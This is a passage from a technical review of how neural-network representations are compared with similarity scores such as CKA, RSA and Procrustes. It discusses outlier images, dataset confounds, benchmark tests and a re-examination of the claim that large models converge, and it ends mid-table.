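Real networks produce outliers of the second kind. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network. In the larger networks, they found a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the later part of the network, that had very high similarity with one another. This "block structure" depended on the size of the network relative to its training set. When they reduced the training data, narrower networks developed blocks too.

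The high CKA between layers in a block came mainly from their first principal component, which explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing that component from every layer made the block almost disappear. The high CKA is therefore limited evidence that the layers all do much the same thing, although some of them could be deleted with little loss of accuracy, which gives that reading some support.

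They also compared networks that differed only in their random seed. Layers outside the blocks were reasonably similar across networks, but the representations inside a block were unique to each network. So the component that dominated a whole series of layers in one network was missing from the others.

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced these components to individual images. They projected every test image onto the first component of layers inside a block. Most images had small projections, but a small group, which they named dominant datapoints, had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, while in another with a different seed they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon,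 a collection of microscope images of tissue, they shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

To check that background colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each image with a plain one in the colour of its top left pixel. These plain images activated the layers in the block even more strongly than the original photographs did. The network that favoured blue backgrounds responded strongly to plain blue and much less to plain white, and the other network did the reverse.

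They then recomputed CKA without the dominant images. Removing the 10% of test images with the largest projections eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough, so about 100 images with similar backgrounds had made a long series of layers appear similar.

Small-sample bias does not explain the blocks, because the study estimated CKA with an unbiased estimator on batches of 256 images, averaged over ten passes through the test set. The blocks still appeared because the activations of different dominant images point in similar directions, as in the row of the table with ten outliers. Changing the kernel, the function that measures how close two inputs are, helped only partly. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but CKA with a cosine or Gaussian kernel was also sensitive to the dominant images.

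Dominant images can bias the CKA score behind a universality claim in either direction, raising it when the same images dominate both layers and lowering it when different images do. The seed-to-seed reference score can be biased too. Two runs of a large network may score low because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white, even if their responses to the remaining 90% of images are similar.

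Deleting the images that reveal the dominant component could hide a real property of the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the blocks reflect genuine statistics of the dataset and are not noise. But the networks didn't need the blocks. Penalising any first component that accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance eliminated them without reducing accuracy, and slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100. Varying the colours of the training images made the blocks fainter. The penalty, along with a few standard techniques such as starting from a pretrained network, also made separately trained networks more similar to each other. The dominant images changed considerably during training, even after the block was clearly visible. It is sensible to report scores both with and without the dominant images.

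Nguyen and colleagues studied image networks trained on fairly small datasets, and they name language as a setting that needs further work. In language models, a likely source of the same problem is the first token of a text, which in many models produces far larger activations than any other token. If a study uses one row per token and includes the first token of every text, those rows could act like the ten outliers in the table. Shuffling all tokens freely would pair most first tokens with other tokens, which would make the real score look highly significant. Shuffling whole documents keeps first tokens paired with each other, so they would raise the shuffled scores too. The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out.

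### Moving some of the inputs

An outlier in only one of two tables lowers their CKA instead. Moving a single row of the random 1,000-row table out to length 100 reduces its CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.3, even though the two tables still agree exactly on the other 999 inputs.

Davari and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Start with a centred table X and pick a subset S that makes up a share ρ of its rows. Make a copy in which every row outside S has moved a distance c in some fixed direction, while the rows in S stay where they are. As c grows, the CKA between X and its copy tends to

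$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean row of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared row length of } X}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where γ is the participation ratio of X. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the limit.

When the moved rows are far enough away, only one of the copy's components matters in the sum, and it separates the moved rows from the rest. CKA then measures how much of X's structure lies along that division. The score stays high if X already separates the two groups widely and collapses if X barely separates them.

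Network A from the four-picture example shows both cases. Moving car and truck further and further away from cat and dog leaves CKA at 0.99, because the difference between those two pairs already accounts for most of the variation in A. Moving only the cat away from the other three lowers CKA to 0.41.

With more inputs, a single point can bring it down almost to zero, because ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes about 1/n. For 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 30 and a point of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005.

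Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a second cube just beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, and a flat boundary still separated the cubes. But linear CKA between the original and moved data dropped below 0.2 after a fairly short move, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance grows. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also dropped, unless the kernel was so narrow that only very close neighbours affected the result.

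For a more realistic test, they used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to its last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 training images, with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations fell quickly to about 0, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to be moved much farther.

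CKA measured the geometry correctly, as it did in the comparison with memorising and untrained networks, because moving one class far away does change the relative distances between points. But the low score isn't evidence that the two versions reflect different learning, because the next layer could use both in exactly the same way.

### Networks trained to have a chosen CKA map

Davari and colleagues also changed CKA inside a working network. They continued training the network to bring the map of CKA between all pairs of its layers close to one they had chosen in advance, while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network. The training procedure gave less weight to matching the map whenever accuracy on validation images dropped too far.

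The original network was 85.9% accurate. The table gives the accuracy after each manipulation.

| Target | Linear CKA | Gaussian-kernel CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They could even make the map resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment they started with wide ResNet-34 networks whose maps had the structure typical of wide networks, and made those maps nearly identical to a thin network's. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. So the features of a CKA map that distinguish wide networks from thin ones aren't necessary for the wide networks' performance.

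They found that training had produced one of these maps by moving a group of images from a single class away from the rest, although the objective did not specify this.

These networks were built deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications. They recommend particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many pretrained models that researchers download. The experiments do show that accuracy places hardly any limit on CKA between layers, so a high or low value cannot by itself support a claim about how the network works.

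### The same models on 23 datasets

So far the networks have changed and the dataset has stayed the same. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the same 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets, including general photographs, photographs of single subjects such as flowers or aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. The paper reports linear CKA for every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores per dataset, and then correlates these scores between every pair of datasets. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

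Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity had stable scores across datasets, but the scores of pairs in the middle varied considerably. Many pairs of supervised models (models trained to predict class labels) were similar on pictures of pets but dissimilar on ImageNet.

The ranking transferred better, with an average correlation of 0.756 between pairs of datasets (standard deviation 0.124). The similarity of two models on one dataset therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in similarity on another. Agreement was highest between datasets of varied everyday photographs and lowest for aircraft and two medical datasets, which look unlike anything else in the set.

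How the models had been trained mattered most. The study had three groups:

- 20 self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of one picture. Their relative similarities were the most consistent across datasets, including their similarities to models from the other groups.
- 14 image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They had the highest similarity to one another, but were less consistent than the self-supervised models.
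- 30 supervised models. These were the least consistent group, and comparisons between supervised and image-text models were less consistent still.

Architecture and model size made much less difference. The kind of training overlaps with other properties. For instance, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with six reference models, a convolutional network and a transformer for each kind of training, and found the same pattern. The result depends somewhat on the score. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, which emphasises close neighbours, supervised models were more consistent with each other than image-text models were.

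They suggest that supervised and image-text models fit their features to the categories they were trained on, so their similarities change when a dataset lacks those categories. They also mention that the choice of layers could explain the result, since the layers they took from the self-supervised models may be further from those models' training task than the layers they took from the others.

The dataset also affects how closely similarity in representation is related to similarity in performance. On datasets with a single subject, pairs of models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues think that models can classify varied photographs in several ways, such as by using the background, but have few ways to distinguish one flower from another. A claim that models become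 more alike as they improve could therefore be true or false depending on the test images.

The number of images also matters. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA on ImageNet with 1 to 40 images from each of its 1,000 classes. Linear CKA stabilised by 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total, while CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. Across 500 random subsets of these sizes, linear CKA varied little, and the Gaussian version varied slightly more even with three times as many images. They used at most 10,000 images per dataset, and fewer from the smaller datasets. Chance levels are higher with fewer images, which may explain part of the variation in absolute scores between datasets.

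A consistent ranking does not replace a null baseline. Two models could keep their place in the ranking on all 23 datasets because they share an architecture or because both preserve the layout of the pixels. The study shows how far a comparison on one dataset generalises to others, but explaining a consistent ranking would require the shuffled and untrained controls on each dataset.

### Different features, same geometry

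A dataset can also make two networks look alike even though they respond to different properties of the images. Suppose one network responds only to the background and another only to the shape of the object. If the animals stand on grass and the vehicles on asphalt, as in the earlier example, both networks will separate the four pictures the same way, and any score based on distances will be high. Adding a picture of a car on grass would reveal the difference.

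Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, study this problem for RSA, which neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains. They call it the mimic effect when systems that process inputs differently have similar geometries, and the modulation effect when the similarity of two systems depends on the test inputs.

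Their simplest example uses 100 points in a plane, in two clusters. One system measures the closeness of two points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters lie in different directions from the origin, points that are far apart are also at a wide angle, and the two systems' tables are highly correlated. When both clusters lie in the same direction, one further out than the other, the distance still separates them but the angle doesn't, and the correlation is low. Only the sample of points differs between the two cases.

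They then built the effect into image classifiers. They took a VGG-16 network trained normally on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between its ten classes. They made copies of the dataset, adding to every image one coloured pixel whose position revealed the class. In one copy, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the class distances in the normal network. In two other copies, the distances between positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances.

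Networks trained on these copies learned to use only the pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was absent. The normal network ignored the pixel. The RSA score between the normal network and the network with matching pixel positions was still close to the ceiling, the score expected between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. On images without the pixel, all three pixel networks had low RSA scores with the normal network.

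The experiment also worked with brain recordings. One study used as its target the activity of macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) in response to 3,200 images from eight categories. Networks that relied on a small white patch, placed to match the brain data, scored as high as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the original images. The main comparison used the average distance for each pair of categories, which leaves only 28 numbers to correlate, but the full table of distances between images gave qualitatively similar results.

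Arranging pixels to match brain data might seem artificial, so in their last study Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories and no brain data. Pixels for animate things lay closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces lay closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Networks trained on these images matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normally trained networks did, whereas networks trained on images with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Categories in real datasets have such a hierarchy in many properties at once. Dogs resemble cats in shape, colour and texture more than they resemble ships, so any of these properties could produce the same pattern of distances.

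Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results show such confounds are possible and plausible, but not that they explain any particular published similarity between networks and brains. They also discuss a philosophical reply, that a representation is just a set of relations among inputs, so two systems with the same geometry have the same representation by definition. Even on this view, the modulation effect remains a problem, because the geometries stop matching when the images change.

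The pixel networks serve as a null baseline for the claim that a model and a brain (or two models) use the same features, because these networks certainly use different ones. In these experiments the baseline score was as high as the real score, so the real score could not support the claim. A permutation test would not have revealed this problem, because the pixel network's distances really did correlate with the target's.

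### Checks on the inputs

Outliers are the easiest of these problems to find. A high share of variance on the first component is a quick warning sign. In the random example, adding the outlier raises this share from roughly 10% to about 55%. One can then rank the inputs by the size of their projection on the first component of each layer, drop the top 1% and then the top 10% from both tables, and recompute the score and its shuffled baseline. In the random example, dropping a single input brings CKA back to 0.01. For comparison, one can drop the same number of inputs at random, which should change the score very little.

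Resampling the inputs also reveals outliers and measures how much the score depends on the sample. In random halves of the 1,000 inputs in the example, half of the draws contain the outlier and give a CKA of about 0.89, while the other half give about 0.02. Two separate clusters of scores are a clear sign that a few inputs are responsible for the difference. The standard bootstrap draws inputs with replacement, and a repeated input matches itself perfectly in both tables. This raises mKNN and restores much of the bias that debiased CKA was designed to remove. Random subsets without repeats avoid this problem.

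Neither check helps against a confound that runs through the whole dataset, such as animals that always stand on grass, because every random subset contains it too. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of datasets and, where a conclusion depends on it, running controlled experiments that vary one property while holding others fixed. They also mention choosing stimuli for which rival models make different predictions. These approaches are harder than dropping outliers because researchers usually don't know which properties of natural images are confounded.

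A study that uses several datasets should report the score on each one, along with that dataset's own chance level and untrained control, because an average hides the variation that Ciernik and colleagues found. At least one dataset should differ clearly from the models' training data. The block structure that Nguyen and colleagues found in networks trained on CIFAR-10 survived mild changes, such as added image corruption or the new classes of CIFAR-100, but the same networks gave very different similarity maps on microscope images.

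## Tests where the right answer is known

The baselines so far check that a score stays low when the claimed relation is absent. A score that was always zero would pass all of them. Corrections can also push a score toward zero, as when the calibrated CKA of Gröger and colleagues fell to zero for real but weak signals. Researchers therefore need to test a score on networks whose true relation they know, or can reasonably assume, to check whether the score detects it.

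### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test of this kind. They train two networks of the same design from different random seeds, then match each layer of the first to the layer of the second with the highest similarity score. If the score works, matched layers should be at the same depth.

They ran the test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with nine candidate layers, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. They also ran it on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. The encoder results depend on where in a sublayer one reads the activations, and the table gives the range over four places.

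| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
| CKA with a medium-width Gaussian kernel | 99.1% | 89–98% |

PWCCA is the weighted version of CCA that Morcos and colleagues used. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance a linear map from the other layer can explain.

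On the convolutional networks, CKA looks like the only usable score. CCA's 1.4% is far worse than guessing, so it must have systematically preferred the wrong layers, probably because its chance level is higher for wider layers. If every position in the image counts as a separate unit, the first two layers have 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 units each. The comparison used the 50,000 training images, so the mean squared correlation between any layer and one of these two is about 0.33 by chance. Between two of the later layers, with 2,304 units each, it is about 0.05. This difference pulls every layer towards the widest layers of the other network.

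The encoder results fit this explanation. All sublayers there have the same width, so none has a built-in advantage, and every score did far better than chance. CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places tested. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that several other studies ran layer-matching tests and that no score was consistently best.

The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job regardless of seed. This is plausible for a small network, but in a large one with a long block of nearly identical layers, even an ideal score might be highest for a neighbour of the right layer. The test also uses only the ranking of the candidates. If a bias added 0.3 to the score of every pair, the accuracy would not change, so an accuracy of 99.3% doesn't show that a CKA of 0.8 has a clear interpretation. Networks might also pass without having learned anything, because wide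 untrained networks of the same design have closely matching representations at each depth.

### Changes that alter behaviour and changes that don't

Ding and colleagues treated a score like a statistical test, which should have sensitivity (it reacts to changes that matter) and specificity (it ignores changes that don't). They began with one intuitive check of each property, using a 12-layer version of the language model BERT.

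To test specificity, they compared models pretrained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than even large differences in depth. CKA did better and distinguished layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

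To test sensitivity, researchers deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared the remainder with the original layer. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. The probe had 80% accuracy on the full last layer, where guessing gives 50%. A good score should register a distance larger than that between models trained from different seeds before the probe's accuracy has dropped much.

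| Score | Share of components deleted before the score registers a difference | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain why CKA reacts so late. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th component. If one deletes some components and compares the result with the original, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},\qquad d_{\text{Procrustes}}=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i}}$$

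where the Procrustes distance is the squared version on tables scaled to unit size. CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so small components hardly count. In network A from the four-picture example, the contrast between animals and vehicles has λ = 16 and the difference between cat and dog has λ = 2. Deleting the smaller component makes cat and dog identical, so no probe could tell them apart any more. CKA with the original is still 0.99. The Procrustes distance rises to 0.11 on its scale from 0 to 2, a small change but a much larger share of its range.

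CCA has the opposite weakness, because it ignores variance. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise mainly to the unimportant components, while layers of the same network tend to preserve those components. That would explain why two layers of one network score as more similar under CCA than corresponding layers of two networks. The Procrustes distance lies between the two, because it weights each component roughly by its variance.

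They then based the tests on measured behaviour instead of intuition. They collected representations that differed in, for example, seed or depth, and measured one behaviour for each, such as probe accuracy. They used the most accurate representation as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and then the rank correlation between the two. The table gives Spearman correlations.

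| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
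| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer (images) | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer (images) | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed (images) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no image results because some layers had more units than there were images.

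Procrustes has a good reputation because it performed consistently. It came first on only one of the six language tasks but second on the other five, while CKA and PWCCA each came last on some. Its average over the language tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and CKA matched it on images. On the task with misleading word overlap, though, bootstrap intervals separated all three scores in most layers, with PWCCA first and CKA last.

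That task also undermines the intuitive specificity check. The 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores, computed from the models' activations on ordinary sentences, partly predicted accuracy on the misleading ones. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a flaw therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

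No score did well on the last tasks in each group (antonyms, numbers and corrupted images), and Ding and colleagues offer these tasks as a challenge for future scores. The models' accuracies may have varied too little. High correlations are unlikely in any case, because each task measures one behaviour and two layers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Known networks in place of brains

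Neuroscientists often use similarity scores to decide which of several networks best models a brain area. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether this procedure could identify the right model when it was among the candidates. They replaced the brain recordings with activations from a known network, the target. The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention. The target had the same architecture as one of the candidates but a different random seed, except when it was MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical. To imitate the limited reach of electrodes, they sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the target.

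The test compared two scores, linear regression and linear CKA. The regression score predicts each unit of the network standing in for the brain from a candidate's layer, then takes the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. Regression picked the right network for most layers, but a wrong candidate scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, the best match for a ResNet18 was CORnet-S, which would have led a neuroscientist to conclude wrongly that the "brain" had recurrent connections. CKA ranked the right network first for the targets tested, though sometimes only narrowly. Its margin was larger with all units than with 3,000.

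Han and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a score has to identify a general design principle when the exact network isn't among the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two classes' CKA scores did not differ significantly at one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16. Their regression scores did not differ significantly at three, six and one layers of these targets, respectively. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two classes overlapped at almost every layer, so a study with a few candidates could easily pick the wrong class.

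The images also affected how clearly the right network stood out. Han and colleagues measured this with an index, the difference between the right network's score and the average score of the wrong networks, divided by the sum of the two. If the right network scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. The index was lower for textures and noise than for synthetic objects or natural photographs, even in early layers. Han and colleagues conclude that natural images are better for identifying the right network. But they had only 135 texture and noise images, compared with 3,000 or more of the other kinds. Ordinary CKA has a much higher chance level with so few inputs, which raises the wrong networks' scores and lowers the index. The number of images may therefore explain part of the difference.

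These conditions were favourable because the networks' responses had no noise and the right model was always among the candidates, and neither is true of real recordings. One comparison also suggests that regression may be close to its limit. AlexNet predicted recordings from the macaque visual cortex as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better. The cortex is not an AlexNet, so a score at that level can't identify the right model.

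*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses the same idea to choose stimuli. It simulates similarity judgements from each layer of each candidate model, adds noise, and counts how often the best match is the model that generated them. Researchers can run such a simulation before collecting data to find out whether their stimuli can distinguish the models.

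### The ReSi benchmark

The tests above compare only a few scores each. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 scores on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets that cover images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). All but the last test use only the final hidden layer.

Two tests take the truth from the models' predictions. Ten models differ only in their seeds, and the score should be lower for pairs that differ more in accuracy or, in the second test, in their individual outputs. The other four tests build the truth into the training:

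- Random labels: models trained with the same share of random labels should resemble each other more than models trained with different shares.
- Shortcuts: the training data contain an artificial feature that gives away the label more or less reliably, and models trained with equally reliable shortcuts should be more alike.
- Augmentation: the same, for models whose training inputs had been altered to the same degree.
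- Layer distance: within one network, layers further apart should be less similar.

The table shows results for six of the scores. Each cell gives the value for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs. The first two columns and the last give rank correlations. The others measure how well the score separates pairs within a group from pairs across groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

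| Score | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06, 0.36 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Procrustes | −0.14, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| RSA | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.97 |
| Neighbour Jaccard | 0.17, −0.11 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.55 |
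| SVCCA | −0.08, 0.29 | 0.47, 0.21 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.20 |
| PWCCA | −0.33, −0.02 | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.35, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.11 |

Neighbour Jaccard is closely related to mKNN. It divides the number of neighbours that two representations share by the number that appear in either list.

No score was best on every test. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but could barely order those of ResNet18. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour Jaccard, which few studies use, was best for images, and other scores based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the better half, while RSA and SVCCA were unremarkable. Results also depended on how the data were prepared. For BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes reached 0.86 without scaling but 0.49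 when both activation matrices were scaled to unit size, so the overall size of the activations must carry information about how much a model memorised.

These numbers need a null baseline too. In the separation tests, random scoring would get roughly the share of pairs that lie within a group. With five groups of five models, that is 50 of 300 pairs, or 0.17, but with two groups it is 20 of 45, or 0.44. A value of 0.43 is therefore well above chance with five groups but about at chance with two. The correlations in the first two columns use only 45 pairs, and those pairs share ten models, so differences like 0.30 against 0.24 mean little.

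The shortcut test also shows how much RSA's results depend on the test images. RSA separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly, although it had not exposed the single-pixel networks of Dujmović and colleagues. Klabunde and colleagues placed random shortcuts on their test images, which pulls the representations of shortcut-reliant models away from the true classes. The pixels of Dujmović and colleagues instead imitated the distances between classes.

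A later study, *From Layers to Networks* (2026), tested new scores on ReSi and a second public benchmark because, in its words, the performance of similarity measures is "very task-dependent".

### Different scores, shared computation

A similarity score can also be low for networks that solve a problem in the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. The networks varied in architecture (four types), activation function (two types of the nonlinear function applied to each unit), size (three), strength of regularisation (four) and random seed (30).

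In the simplest task, a network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and has to remember the latest signal in each, which gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations. SVCCA grouped the trained networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. This suggested that the networks had learned different solutions.

To study how the networks' activity evolves over time, Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points, states that a network stays in as long as the input doesn't change. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one per combination, at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable points between them steer the activity from one corner to another when a signal arrives. To compare networks, the researchers started each one 100 times close to each fixed point, recorded where it went, and turned the results into a graph of transition probabilities.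 Networks of different designs looked much more alike by the distance between these graphs than by SVCCA.

The second task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, gave a similar result. Each network had one fixed point per frequency, and the activity around it oscillated at close to the right rate. In the third task, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. All designs kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the simplest design used a single direction for it, while the more elaborate ones used many. In this task, the fixed points still differed somewhat by activation function.

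This task also revealed a failure of SVCCA, which could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained network than to another trained network with a different activation function. The activation function affected the score more than the network's ability to do the task did.

A null baseline wouldn't reveal this error, because the trained networks are related and would pass a permutation test. Their scores are still too low for the claim one wants to test, so a low score is weak evidence against a claim that two models share a computation.

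The agreement between fixed points also needs a baseline. A network that can hold eight different memories needs something like eight stable states, so part of the agreement follows from the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to discard the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, because their method can't compare graphs of different sizes. This makes the remaining networks look somewhat more uniform.

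### Competing definitions of similarity

These tests rest on conflicting assumptions about what makes two networks similar. Layer matching is based on the assumption that changing the seed doesn't matter, but Ding and colleagues found that seeds can change behaviour a great deal. A score that is sensitive to seeds therefore does worse on layer matching and better on their test.

Han and colleagues counted it as an error when a network of one design best matched a network of another. But if different designs can arrive at the same computation, as the recurrent networks did, some of those matches may correctly reflect shared computation. Testing a measure against behaviour also depends on what similarity means. Davari and colleagues changed CKA drastically with almost no change in accuracy, which counts against CKA if similarity means equal behaviour but not if it means equal geometry.

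The same problem affects tests based on model families. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks scores by how well they separate one family of models from another, and finds that scores with stricter rules for aligning two representations do better. It acknowledges that the criterion comes from human intuition and that models from different families may really converge. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, scores that preserve geometry or the tuning of single units separated families best, while scores of linearly accessible information separated them only weakly. The weak separation could mean that those scores are poor, or that the families really do contain much the same linearly accessible information. The test can't distinguish these possibilities.

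The most useful test for a study is therefore one built around its specific claim. Cui and colleagues, for example, tested whether a score could pick out trained pairs among random ones. The test should also use the same sample size as the study. Kornblith and colleagues matched layers using tens of thousands of inputs, so a study with 500 inputs can't rely on their 99.3% accuracy and would have to repeat the test with 500.

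## Re-testing the claim that large models converge

Several research groups have applied the baselines above to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Four of them re-analysed nearly the same data in 2026 and disagree about what, if anything, converges.

### The claim and the original evidence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) conjectured that models trained on only one type of data, such as images or text, will still come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

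It is less clear what the models would converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Shi and colleagues state the claim in a testable form. In its idealised version, two models agree on the distance between every pair of inputs, a much stronger condition than sharing some nearest neighbours.

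Huh and colleagues drew their evidence from 1,024 captioned pictures in WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to each vision model and the captions to each language model, then stored the activations in tables where matching rows correspond to a picture and its caption. Each row for a language model averages its activations over the caption's tokens. After clipping extreme values and scaling each row to unit length, they computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

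These raw scores are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol in *Back into Plato's Cave* and obtained 0.135 for the image model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter language model. A picture and its caption therefore share about 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. The main evidence for convergence was that the score rose with the quality of the language model, measured by how well it predicts text. According to Koepke and colleagues, the original study turned to mKNN because it found only a weak trend with CKA.

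### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs in all. The vision models included DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of CKA for two layers of pure noise is 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest, so wider models could appear more alike without converging.

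They calibrated the highest score over all layer pairs by shuffling the captions. They then correlated each score, before and after calibration, with the language models' capability ranking.

| Score | Before | After | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 | 204 |
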